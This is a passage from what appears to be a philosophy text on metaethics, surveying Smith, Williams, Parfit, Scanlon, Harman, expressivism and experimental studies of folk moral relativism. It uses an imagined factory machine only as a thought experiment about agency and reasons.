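Smith's argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994) concerns what people would want if they were fully rational. It has three premises:

1. Much as on Joyce's account, what I have reason to do is what I would want myself to do if I were fully rational. For Smith, this includes having desires that fit together into a coherent whole.
2. A desire that survives my own reflection may still be an accident of how I started out. To give me a reason, it must be one that every possible fully rational agent would share.
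3. Fully rational agents would come to share desires, including moral ones such as wanting people to flourish or to be treated with respect.

It follows that everyone has reason to act morally, whatever they want now.

Smith's claim allows rational people to have different tastes in drinks. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that anyone who preferred wine would have a reason to go to the local wine bar, because he counts such a preference as part of the person's circumstances. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replies that this works for tastes but not for ideals. Some people want to keep dressing fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, while others treat fashion as a matter of taste. For Smith's claim to be true, rational agents would have to agree about all such ideals, as well as about morality.

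Sobel also rejects the second premise. He thinks it is coherent to hold that his own optional projects give reasons to him but not to other people. An egoist can say the same about his own interests.

An example from the American philosopher Gilbert Harman challenges the third premise. He imagined a successful criminal who avoids harming members of his own organisation but has no qualms about harming anyone else. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* points out that Smith requires unanimity, so if this man could be fully rational, we should doubt that there are any moral facts at all. It would be strange if one rational criminal meant that everybody else had no moral reasons either.

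In 1994, Smith replied that the criminal is intellectually arrogant because he sticks to his opinion when almost everyone disagrees with him. Smith withdrew this reply in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), where he calls his original attempt a failure. He now imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", who consider each other's arguments carefully. One ends up a utilitarian, and the other bases morality on principles that people could justify to each other. Each has a coherent set of beliefs and desires. To say which of them is being arrogant, we would already have to know what ideally rational people would want, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

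Smith's new argument begins with what makes something good of its kind. Just as a good parasite lives successfully off its host, a good agent reliably does what it has most reason to do. It may fail to do this if its later desires undermine its earlier plans or if other agents interfere. Smith argues that ideal agents would be most reliable if they all wanted everyone to have the abilities needed to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and if none wanted to interfere with anyone else. He concludes that these desires are part of being an ideal agent, and that every agent therefore has reason to help others and not interfere with them.

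The machine benefits if *other* agents don't interfere with it, but it is less clear why its own restraint makes it a better agent. A parasite that crowds out its rivals is no worse as a parasite. Smith answers that an agent who relies on being stronger than everyone else is fragile, since it would fail if the others were stronger. But the machine's restraint does not make its neighbours any more restrained. Smith's comparison avoids this problem by supposing that ideal agents live only among other ideal agents, which is the assumption an egoist would question. He also defers the argument that his account of an ideal agent is the best one.

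On Smith's original view, a highly rational amoralist would lose his amoral desires as his beliefs became truer and his desires more coherent. On Smith's later view, the amoralist could keep those desires and plan brilliantly, but he would still not be an ideal agent.

### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's argument and Smith's new one are versions of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objected to all such views. Suppose a constitutivist proves that being an agent requires having an aim that leads to morality. The sceptic can reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks that aim.

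The objection compares agency to a game. Anyone who plays chess must move the bishop diagonally, but this rule gives no reason to a person who doesn't want to play. If agency is similar, its rules bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that reason must come from outside the rules.

Ferrero (2009) replies in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that agency differs from every game. A chess player who wonders whether chess is worth her time has to stop thinking about moves and consider her life as a whole. Someone who wonders whether to be an agent is still weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even a person considering suicide is asking whether there is good enough reason for it. A shmagent who asks for a reason is therefore already an agent, and one who never asks raises no objection.

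Ferrero's reply works against a sceptic who argues. Enoch has since objected that being unable to avoid doing something does not show that we ought to do it. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also finds the objection overrated, but argues that both sides have misunderstood where agency's norm gets its authority.

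The constitutivist's larger problem is how much to include in agency. Ferrero defines it as the capacity to act on reasons and to ask for and give them, and he does not try to derive any moral rule from this. The factory machine can compare plans, explain why it chose one, and ask its suppliers to explain a delay. If this makes it an agent, then an agent can take the steel. A constitutivist could define agency to require respect for other agents as well. The machine would then be a shmagent, but it could still plan just as well, and it could ask why it should want to respect other agents. A highly rational amoralist would also be impossible by definition, so no study of actual people or machines could count for or against the constitutivist's claim.

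## The view that moral reasons hold even for agents they cannot move

Rationalists look for something in the thief, such as his agency or his need for freedom, that commits him to morality. Many moral realists think he has a reason not to steal even if there is no such thing to be found. According to the British philosopher Derek Parfit and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, the harm that a theft does to its victim is itself a reason not to steal. A man who is indifferent to that harm has this reason as much as a man who cares, and he would still have it even if a lifetime of clear thinking never made him care. He could therefore hear a sound argument, based on a decisive reason not to steal, and still steal.

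The philosopher Bernard Williams was the main opponent of this view. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he called a reason internal if it depends on motives the agent already has, and external if it would hold without them. He argued that there are no external reasons.

### What a person could reach by deliberating

Williams calls an agent's existing motives the agent's "subjective motivational set". It contains desires in the ordinary sense, as well as loyalties, projects, emotional habits and dispositions to value things, none of which has to be selfish. In Williams's later formulation, a person has a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads from this set to doing it.

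For Williams, the reasoning that leads from an agent's motives to a reason must be free of factual mistakes. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic, and the bottle he takes for gin contains petrol. Williams says that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. Parfit, who believes that all reasons are external, makes a similar point in *Reasons and motivation* (1997). Someone who jumps into a canal without noticing that it is frozen has a motive for jumping, but also has a reason not to jump that he doesn't know about. Both philosophers therefore agree that people can be wrong about their reasons, but they disagree about whether a reason has to be connected to the agent's motives.

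For Williams, deliberation involves more than finding means to ends. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would make it entertaining. Someone with two projects may see that he can finish one before starting the other. Imagining an outcome vividly can also destroy a desire for it or create a new one. Williams thinks there is no sharp line between such reasoning and inspiration or conversion, so a person with only a little sympathy may have many moral reasons he has never noticed.

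Williams's view still has the harsh consequence that a man who needs medicine has no reason to take it if he really does not want to be well and no amount of deliberation would change this. When a man says he doesn't care about his health, we usually go on telling him that he has a reason to take his medicine, because we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. Foot, by contrast, came to believe that her young smoker has a reason to stop even if he really doesn't care about his health.

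### Owen Wingrave and the cruel husband

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family of soldiers insists that family honour requires him to join the army. He hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. His relatives might say that there is a reason for him to join, and they would not take this back on learning what he wants. Williams asks what they could mean by this claim.

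If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist for that reason. But an external reason would exist even while he had no motive to enlist, so its existence alone could not explain why he enlisted. He would also have to believe he had that reason. Williams grants that a man who believed family honour was a reason to enlist would have some motive to do so. But if Owen believed this only because his family's rhetoric had carried him away, his belief would not show that they were right. A defender of external reasons needs Owen to acquire the belief and the motive by thinking about the matter correctly.

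Williams thinks this is impossible, because deliberation has to start from some motive. If Owen has a motive that would lead him by sound deliberation to enlist, he already had an internal reason. If he doesn't, he has nothing to deliberate from. One might answer that every rational person is already disposed to do whatever he believes there is reason to do, so coming to believe he had a reason to enlist would be enough to motivate Owen. Williams replies that this only postpones the problem, since we still don't know what the content of that belief would be.

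Williams's argument assumes that a person can come to think correctly about what to do only by deliberating. McDowell, who had earlier replied to Foot, denied this. He argued that someone might need a conversion or a better upbringing to see what he had missed. Similarly, someone who learns to enjoy difficult music by listening to it for years did not come to enjoy it by reasoning, but he may now hear something that was there from the start. McDowell's reply seems fair.

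Williams gives a more disturbing example in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1995). A man treats his wife badly. When someone tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, he answers that he does not care, and nothing else he cares about gives him a reason either. Williams is willing to call the man selfish and brutal, and to say it would be better if he were nicer. He refuses only to say that the man has a reason to be nicer. In his 1979 paper, Williams also avoids assuming that "he ought to" means the same as "he has a reason to", so someone who accepts his argument can still think that the husband ought to change.

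Scanlon replied in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that the words Williams allows himself already imply a reason. To call a man inconsiderate is to say that he fails to respond to something he should. If his wife's misery gives him no reason to act differently, it's unclear why ignoring it is a fault.

Manne (2011), in *Not by Reasons Alone*, answers this on Williams's side by distinguishing between evaluating a person and telling him what to do. On her account, we give someone reasons to direct him, and some people are almost literally deaf to moral directions. Lacking moral reasons to reform is part of what makes a person wicked, which explains how the husband can be terrible without having a reason to change. But Manne also thinks that people like him fail to recognise their relationships to others, and Scanlon could again ask why that is a failing if those relationships give the husband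 no reason to do anything.

### Brink's amoralist

The American philosopher David Brink defends a form of realism that claims less than Parfit's and Scanlon's. In *Externalist Moral Realism* (1986), he argues that an amoralist could mean by "moral" what the rest of us mean and still be unmoved. Such people may be rare only because sympathy is widely shared, not because of what moral words mean.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell extends the argument from motives to reasons in *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005). When the amoralist asks, "Why should I be moral?", he is asking whether he has any reason to do what morality demands. If he meant the moral "should", the question would be as empty as Foot's tautology. His question seems sensible, but if moral demands gave everyone a reason by definition, anyone who asked it would be confused. Brink and Chappell conclude that the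 answer also depends on what rationality requires and on facts about people and the world. So one could agree with Brink that stealing is wrong as a matter of fact and still doubt that the indifferent man has a reason to stop, which is why Parfit and Scanlon have to argue separately that he does.

Chappell's claim that the amoralist conclusively refutes internalism about both motives and reasons is too strong, because people react differently to the imagined case. Bromwich (2013), for example, expects us to be baffled by someone who agrees that an act is right but is not moved to do it. The amoralist's question about reasons is harder to dismiss, because many people who care about morality have asked it too.

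### Future agony and future Tuesdays

Parfit used a nonmoral example to argue that some reasons do not depend on what a person now wants. He claimed that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony. But we can imagine someone who has no present desire to avoid it and would not form one after thinking carefully about the facts. Subjective theories base a person's reasons on the desires he has now, or would have after such thought, so they imply that this person has no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit concluded that these theories are false.

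Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, explains why the objection about future agony is more troubling for subjectivists than the usual objection about morality. Many subjectivists already accept that a sufficiently callous person may have no reason to be moral. It is much harder to accept that someone may have no reason to avoid agony next week.

Sobel accepts that we all have such a reason, but thinks a subjectivist can explain it. He points out that Parfit himself held that no sensation is bad in itself, and that agony is bad only because the sufferer intensely dislikes the sensation. Parfit insisted that disliking something differs from wanting it to stop, partly because we can dislike only what we are feeling now, but can have desires about the future. Sobel replies that dislikes may still be a kind of desire, and an especially trustworthy kind, because a person in pain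 knows exactly what he is disliking. Ventham (2018), in *Subjective Normativity*, goes further and argues that an experience is unpleasant because the person having it wants it to stop.

These replies work well for present pain. But the dislike a person will feel next week does not exist yet, and Parfit told Sobel that he put more weight on this point than on the difference between dislikes and desires. A subjectivist can respond by also counting a person's future attitudes. His theory would still base reasons on the agent's attitudes, but it would no longer be Williams's, which requires a route from the agent's present motives. Williams would presumably have to say of the man facing agony what he said of the man who needs medicine.

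Even if Parfit is right, his argument does not establish that there are moral reasons. Someone could accept that his own future agony gives him a reason because he will hate it, but deny that anyone else's agony gives him one. Parfit thought that other people's suffering matters too, but this claim needs a separate defence.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday, although he knows that he will suffer just as much on a Tuesday as on any other day. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational, even though the man has no false beliefs.

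Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends a man who does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. She thinks that a person's reasons follow from his own values, and that someone whose values are fully coherent makes no mistake, however eccentric those values are. Her view implies that a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued torturing people for fun would have reason to do it. Street accepts this, and argues that such people seem mistaken mainly because we have not imagined them in enough detail.

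Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes Street's defence, which considers two cases. In the first, the man's attitude changes at midnight and he bitterly regrets having chosen the Tuesday operation. He is then like several people at war over one body, with the Monday self plotting against the Tuesday self, and we may object to how one treats the other without finding either irrational. In the second, he is just as indifferent to pain on Tuesdays themselves. Street calls this agent Indy and imagines that a strange evolutionary history made him this way. On Tuesdays Indy feels pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals, so it is sensible for him to schedule his operations then.

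Chappell objects that Indy is sensible only because he does not really suffer on Tuesdays. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. To test this, Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. If he chose Tuesday, a machine would first convince him that it was Wednesday, so his usual detachment would not help. Choosing Wednesday would show that Indy wasn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would no longer seem sensible.

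Chappell's example is a better test of Parfit's claim, because the suffering on the two days differs only in how bad it is. But it doesn't prove that choosing Tuesday is a mistake. Street can say that the man is extremely strange but still coherent, and at this point both sides are relying on intuitions about the case. The case is also less like theft than a realist might hope, because a preference that depends on the day of the week looks arbitrary to everyone, while most people care a great deal about whether pain will be their own or a stranger's.

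### Whether talk of external reasons is bluff

Williams thought that people who tell someone like Owen he has a reason often hope he has some suitable motive deep down. If they know he has none and still insist, they imply that he is being irrational, which Williams called "bluff". In his view, they may mean little more than that things would be better if he did what they want. He also pointed out that the Wingraves hardly mean that rational deliberation would lead Owen to enlist. A philosopher who thinks external reasons involve this claim about deliberation has to explain why the Wingraves would mean something different by the same words.

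The charge of bluff is most effective against someone who thinks the cruel husband is irrational, which Parfit and Scanlon do not have to say. Parfit (2001) distinguishes what we have reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for us to do. Scanlon calls people "irrational" only when they fail to act on what they themselves judge to be reasons. Both can therefore agree with Williams that the trouble with an egoist is not usually irrationality, while still holding that the husband is wrong about what reasons he has.

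It remains unclear whether saying that an agent has a reason that cannot move him adds anything to disapproving of him. Scanlon and Parfit answer by comparing reasons for action with reasons for belief, much as critics of Mackie do. Suppose the butler's fingerprints are on the murder weapon, but his mother will not believe that he is guilty, whatever anyone shows her. When we say that she has a reason to believe it, we are saying something about the evidence, not just disapproving of her. So the fact that a reason doesn't move someone doesn't show that they lack it.

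Williams could accept this example. The mother already believes that people leave fingerprints on what they touch, so she could reason soundly from her own beliefs to the conclusion, and only her love for her son stops her. A closer parallel to the husband would be a man who could not reach the right conclusion from his own beliefs, for example because he did not think the past was any guide to the future. Most of us would still say that he had reason to expect the sun to rise. If so, applying Williams's argument to belief would mean rejecting something nearly everyone accepts. But Williams can reply that action is different, because the man who ignores the past will keep being surprised, while the husband may live as he likes and never find that anything has gone wrong for him.

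Manne doubts that the comparison helps moral philosophers much. People who study knowledge have to explain what makes evidence good and how new information can undermine it, not just say that evidence gives us reasons, so we should expect a similar explanation of reasons for action.

Manne suggests a compromise, in which objective values provide reasons but a person's desires can veto them. In her example, Vincent van Gogh writes to an advice columnist to ask whether he should give up painting for a respectable job. He is poor and uncomfortable, but says he doesn't care about comfort or fame. If he means it, his discomfort hardly seems to be a reason to stop painting. Manne's view explains this without implying that comfort is worthless. However, it has the same result as Williams's view in the case of the husband. Although his wife's happiness is valuable, his indifference prevents it from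 giving him a reason.

### Blame and the wish for respect

Blaming someone seems to imply that he had a reason to act differently. If Williams is right, the person often had no such reason, so Williams needed to explain why blame is common and sometimes works. He suggested that blame can work by treating a person as though he already had the reason, which may lead him to acquire it. Philosophers call this "proleptic" blame. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, compares it to a parent who hands a teenager the car keys and says "I trust you", without quite trusting him, in the hope of making him trustworthy.

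Tsai's main example is a man who barges into a colleague's office without knocking. If he cares about other people's privacy, his colleague's annoyance reminds him to be more careful. If he doesn't care about privacy but wants her to respect him, he learns from her annoyance that her respect depends on whether he knocks. He now has an internal reason to knock, though on Williams's view he had none when he barged in. At first he knocks only to keep her respect. Tsai thinks the man may later come to value privacy for its own sake, much as a child who shares toys to avoid punishment may grow up to be generous.

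Advice can also help create the reason it mentions, but it need not be false, because it concerns what someone will have reason to do. Blame appears to rest on a fiction because it concerns the reasons someone had in the past. Bagley, in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, suggests that the claim that he had those reasons is sometimes not exactly false. A person's existing attitudes may support several conclusions equally well, making it indeterminate how much reason he had to consider other people.

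If the cruel husband wants his friends to think well of him, their disgust may give him a reason to treat his wife better. But at first, his wish for respect gives him a reason only to *seem* decent. He could satisfy it by being charming whenever his friends visit, just as the indifferent thief could satisfy the same wish by stealing in secret. Blame gives either man a reason to behave well in private only if he comes to care about something besides his reputation.

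Tsai also worries that this kind of blame, which relies on a person's wish for respect, involves a veiled threat. It resembles saying over dinner plans, "If we go for fast food, I am not going to respect you," which is manipulative. The less a person shares our values, the more we have to rely on that threat, and the closer blame comes to coercion.

Tsai says that blame cannot reach someone who cares neither about the people he harms nor about what anyone thinks of him. Yet we ordinarily blame callous people without checking whether they want our respect, and Ng (2022), in *Blame Without Reasons*, describes this as a challenge to Williams's view of reasons. Parfit and Scanlon can say that we are right to blame such people because they had a reason to act differently. Williams can still call such a man brutal and help the man's wife get away from him, but he cannot say that the man ignored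 a reason he had.

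## What speakers mean when they judge people with other ends

Williams avoided assuming that "he ought to" implies "he has a reason to". Gilbert Harman, who held a similar view of reasons, thought that the implication holds for a large class of moral judgments, and that ordinary speakers already respect it. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), his evidence was how certain sentences sound. We can easily say that Hitler was evil, or that what he did was wrong, but Harman found it odd, and somehow too weak, to say that it was wrong *of Hitler* to order the extermination of the Jews, or that he ought not to have done so.

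Harman used "inner judgments" to mean claims about what a person ought to do, or what it is right or wrong of them to do. When we make these claims, we assess a person's choice by considerations that the person could have acted on. We don't assume that anyone could have acted on our considerations when we judge only an act or its outcome, or when we call an institution unjust or a person an enemy, so we can make these judgments about anyone.

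Harman also imagined visitors from outer space who have no concern for human life. They have no reason to avoid something just because it would injure us. We would fight them and think of them as enemies, but Harman thought it odd to say that they ought not to attack us. He said the same of a contented employee of a murder syndicate who has orders to kill a bank manager. Only one life is at stake in that case, so the size of Hitler's crime can't fully explain why such sentences sound odd.

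On Harman's analysis, someone who makes an inner judgment is saying what an agent ought to do, given certain considerations and motivating attitudes. The speaker doesn't mention the attitudes because he assumes that he, his audience and the agent all share them. This is a strict form of the conditional reading, since the person being judged must share the end too. Harman thought the attitudes are intentions to keep a tacit agreement as long as others keep it. This would explain why most people think harming someone is worse than failing to help. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would lose from a strong duty to help, so a bargain between unequal parties would produce a firm rule against harm and a weaker one about helping.

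The odd sound of these sentences is weak evidence, because a true remark can sound odd when it is much too mild. Calling a man inconsiderate for burning down his neighbour's house would sound strange, but it would be true. Foot also understood ordinary usage differently. She observed that we do not take back "he shouldn't steal" on learning that the thief doesn't care.

In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes asking students about invulnerable Martians who have "no reason whatsoever" to refrain from harming people. Some students say at once that it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm us. Others say that it would be wrong, but withdraw this when Harman reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain and asks whether harming us can then be wrong of them. A third group protests that they thought he meant no *selfish* reason, and that the Martians must have a moral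 one. Harman counts the first two groups as relativists. But his question invites the second group to accept that an act can be wrong of someone only if they have a reason not to do it, which is the point in dispute. Foot would have answered that it can be wrong without such a reason, and Harman's list includes no students who agree with her.

Harman came to rely less on ordinary meaning. Finlay (2017) notes in *Disagreement Lost and Found* that in a 1996 book Harman offers relativism as a charitable way to count ordinary moral claims as true, not as an account of what speakers mean by them.

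### Talking past each other

Finlay's version of the conditional reading doesn't require the outsider to share the end, so it allows the sentences that Harman gave up. But it has difficulty with cases where the outsider disputes the judgment.

Suppose the factory machine can talk, and it tells the owner of the steel that there is nothing wrong with taking it. If the machine means that taking the steel won't reduce the factory's output, this is true. The owner replies that taking it is wrong, meaning that people cannot feel secure in what they own if others help themselves, and this is also true. Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, give an example of two remarks that are compatible in this way. Kara, in Australia, says "It's raining here", and Tim, in Boston, says "It's not raining here". Nobody would say that Kara and Tim disagree, but the owner and the machine certainly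 seem to.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed this kind of objection in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who had imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water", they are talking about that other liquid, and a visitor from Earth who learns this does not disagree with them.

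On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame each other. But suppose that our use of the words ultimately follows what does the most good overall, while theirs follows strict rules, such as never breaking a promise. Horgan and Timmons attribute this difference to temperament, since Twin Earthlings feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily. Most of us think that the two peoples disagree about what is wrong. If "wrong" worked like "water", a visitor who learned all this would conclude instead that they were talking about different things.

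Horgan and Timmons aimed their example at realists who held that "wrong" refers to whatever natural property guides our use of it, but it is just as awkward for the conditional reading, which implies that the two peoples are talking about different ends. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow defend theories that define moral words in non-moral terms, and argue that disagreement between communities poses no special problem for these theories. A defender of the conditional reading needs a reply of this kind, and the obvious one is that people can disagree without contradicting each other.

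### Disagreement without contradiction

If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", they disagree, though neither has said anything true or false. Khoo and Knobe use this example, but the idea goes back to the American philosopher Charles Stevenson, who distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude in the 1930s and 1940s. People disagree in attitude when they have opposed desires or preferences about the same thing and cannot both get their way. Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2023), in *It's common sense*, found that ordinary speakers also count these as disagreements.

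Finlay uses this idea to defend his theory. He points out that every theory of "ought" has to explain how people can sometimes disagree without contradicting each other, because what someone ought to do can depend on what the speaker knows. Suppose one of Max's friends says that he ought to leave by the back door, which is the best advice given what she knows. Another friend knows that the police are waiting there and says, "No, he ought to mingle with the crowd." Each claim may be true relative to what its speaker knows, but the friends still disagree because they prefer that Max do different things. Finlay extends this account to speakers who ultimately want different things. In calling the act "wrong", the owner demands that the machine leave the steel alone, and the machine rejects that demand.

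The owner might also say "That's false", which looks harder to explain if what the machine said is true. Gunnar Björnsson and Finlay answer that when people call a remark true or false, they are sometimes assessing a different claim from the one the speaker made. If someone says, "According to the timetable, there's a train at nine", and you reply, "No, that's wrong, they cancelled it", you mean that there is no train at nine, not that he misread the timetable. Similarly, the owner may be interested in how taking the steel affects people's security, not in how it affects the factory's output.

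Another proposal is that the owner and the machine disagree about which standard the word "wrong" should stand for. Similarly, people who argue about whether chess is a sport may agree about everything that happens in a chess match, but care about the answer because sports get public money. The proposal works well for some moral disputes, such as whether a mean but lawful sale was "unfair". But if the owner and the machine agreed to use two separate words, one for what threatens people's property and another for what reduces output, they would settle the dispute about vocabulary and still be at odds over the steel.

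Finlay tentatively prefers the explanation from conflicting preferences, though he recognises that it raises a new problem, which he calls "found agreement". If conflicts other than contradiction can count as disagreement, we have to show which kind does. A burglar and a householder have conflicting preferences about the silver, but they may agree that burglary is wrong. Finlay can say that moral disagreement requires people to express such a conflict through moral claims. He has more difficulty explaining an amoralist who reads Aristotle's defence of slavery and concludes that Aristotle was mistaken. If this man doesn't care whether anyone is a slave, he has no preference that conflicts with Aristotle's. Internalists would deny that such a man is possible, but then Finlay's explanation depends on their being right.

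### Expressivism

Finlay thinks that a moral claim states a fact and also conveys an attitude. Expressivists think that a moral sentence gets its meaning from the attitude it expresses. Stevenson suggested that "This is wrong" amounts roughly to "I disapprove of this; do so as well." The philosophers Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard later developed more careful versions of this view. Blackburn tried to show that people can properly talk about moral truth and moral mistakes even if their moral claims only express attitudes. Gibbard first took moral judgments to express acceptance of norms, and later said that judgments about what to do are like plans.

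Expressivists can easily explain Moral Twin Earth. We and the Twin Earthlings both use "wrong" to express disapproval, so we mean the same thing by it. We disagree because we disapprove of different things. Unlike the Twin Earthlings, the machine may not disapprove of anything. If it only predicts what will keep output high, an expressivist may say that it isn't making a moral judgment.

The main difficulty for expressivism concerns sentences in which moral words occur without expressing any attitude. The British philosopher Peter Geach drew attention to arguments like this one:

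- Stealing is wrong.
- If stealing is wrong, then getting your little brother to steal is wrong.
- So getting your little brother to steal is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid. But someone who says only the second sentence doesn't express disapproval of stealing, and may think there is nothing wrong with it. If "stealing is wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval it expresses, it seems to mean something different in the first sentence than in the second. The argument would then be no better than inferring that a man has money in the bank from the fact that he is sitting on a river bank.

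Blackburn's early answer was that the second premise expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of stealing but not of getting your brother to steal. Someone who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion therefore has a combination of attitudes that he disapproves of. Critics objected that such a person has contradicted himself, whereas Blackburn's account treats his mistake as only a moral fault.

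Gibbard's answer comes closer to ordinary logic. He treats each judgment as ruling out some combinations of facts and complete plans for living. The first two lines together rule out every plan that permits getting your brother to steal, so no combination remains for someone who accepts them and denies the third. But this assumes that we already understand how planning attitudes can be inconsistent, and negation makes that hard to explain. One person can fail to think that stealing is wrong, a second can think that stealing is *not* wrong, and a third can think that *not* stealing is wrong. If thinking something wrong is just disapproving of it, the first person doesn't disapprove of stealing and the third disapproves of not stealing. That leaves no attitude for the second, who thinks stealing is permissible. Expressivists can add a separate attitude of tolerance, but they then have to explain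 why tolerating stealing is inconsistent with disapproving of it.

The conditional reading avoids these problems because it treats "stealing is wrong" as a factual claim that means the same thing after "if" or "not". It also explains why a moral word after "if" puts no pressure on anyone, since a speaker who only supposes that stealing is wrong isn't demanding anything. Some philosophers combine belief and attitude in other ways. In *A Hybrid Theory of Ethical Thought and Discourse*, Johnson (2022) criticizes most of these hybrid theories, including Finlay's, and defends one in which moral judgments involve both beliefs and motivating feelings.

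### Experiments on ordinary speakers

All these theories rest on claims about what people would say, and psychologists have tested some of those claims. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, asked 50 Princeton students to rate 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. They then told each student that someone else had disagreed with statements the student felt strongly about, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was. They combined the answers into a score from 1 to 3, where 3 is the most objective. Factual statements averaged 2.91, ethical statements 2.56, conventions 2.00 and matters of taste 1.34. In a second experiment with 76 students, ethical statements averaged 2.60, which was not significantly lower than the 2.70 for factual statements.

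The students' answers varied greatly with the topic. In the second experiment, 83 per cent thought there could be a correct answer about whether robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad, but only 17 per cent thought so about whether assisted death is permissible. Only 9 of the 76 students gave the same answer for all eight ethical statements.

These results seem to favour Mackie's claim that people take moral judgments to be objective. But the students presumably imagined the other person as someone much like themselves. If two people share an end and disagree about whether an act is wrong, the conditional reading also implies that at least one of them is mistaken. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) makes a similar point about the seasons. Two Americans who disagree about whether January is a winter month can't both be right, but an American and an Australian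 can.

Sarkissian and colleagues asked 223 students in New York to consider two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case, a classmate judges the act wrong and a second judge thinks it permissible. Depending on the group, the second judge was a fellow student, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a "Pentar", an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. Agreement fell steadily as the second judge became more alien. The same pattern appeared among 151 students in Singapore, and again when 61 students considered all three versions of the second judge side by side.

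Khoo and Knobe then asked whether people who think both judges could be correct still think the judges disagree. Their first experiment had 248 participants. Some rated whether at least one judgment must be incorrect, while others rated whether it was appropriate for one speaker to reject the other's claim by saying "No". In the second experiment, which had 521 participants, Khoo and Knobe asked directly whether the two speakers disagree instead of asking about "No". The table gives the average ratings from both sets of studies.

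| Study and statement rated | Judge from same culture | Judge from Amazonian tribe | Extraterrestrial judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues, New York: one must be wrong | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, all three judges side by side: one must be wrong | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Khoo and Knobe, first experiment: one must be incorrect | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Khoo and Knobe, first experiment: saying "No" is appropriate | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
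| Khoo and Knobe, second experiment: one must be incorrect | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Khoo and Knobe, second experiment: the speakers disagree | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

People still see a disagreement with the extraterrestrial, but they become less sure that anyone must be incorrect. A third experiment, with 299 participants, found no significant gap between these two judgments when an extraterrestrial claimed that Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter. Khoo and Knobe conclude that a theory of moral language should allow that people can disagree without contradicting each other. They suggest that speakers disagree when they make conflicting proposals about what to accept in a conversation, an idea that resembles Finlay's.

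This supports the conditional reading, though the effect is smaller than it may sound. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of 3.8 and 4.2 are close to the midpoint, so on average people neither accepted nor rejected the claim that someone must be incorrect. Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so the experiments don't directly show how many people would say both that the speakers disagree and that neither need be incorrect.

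To test whether participants meant only that the outsider was sincere or reasonable, Sarkissian and colleagues divided 90 students at Duke University between two questions. Some were asked whether at least one judge must be incorrect, and others whether at least one must lack a good reason for his belief. For moral cases involving the Amazonian judge, the average answer was 2.9 for the first question and 4.4 for the second. Students were thus readier to say that someone lacked a good reason for his belief than that he was incorrect, the opposite of what we would expect if they had meant only that the outsider was sincere or reasonable.

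These experiments do not test Harman's claim about Hitler and the Martians. Horace and Dylan are human in every version, and the experiments vary who judges them. In one study, Sarkissian and colleagues did vary the agent, making him American for some of the 118 students and Algerian for others, and found no overall effect. But changing the agent's nationality does not make him a being with no concern for human life. To test Harman's claim, they would have had to ask whether it was wrong of a Pentar to stab someone.

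### Newer studies and doubts about the method

FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the work of Sarkissian and colleagues, a successful one published by Cova and colleagues in 2018. *Children's developing metaethical judgments* reports a similar experiment with 136 children aged four, six and nine. Only the nine-year-olds were more likely to say that two people who disagreed could both be right when one was an extraterrestrial, so children seem to start out thinking that moral disagreements have one right answer.

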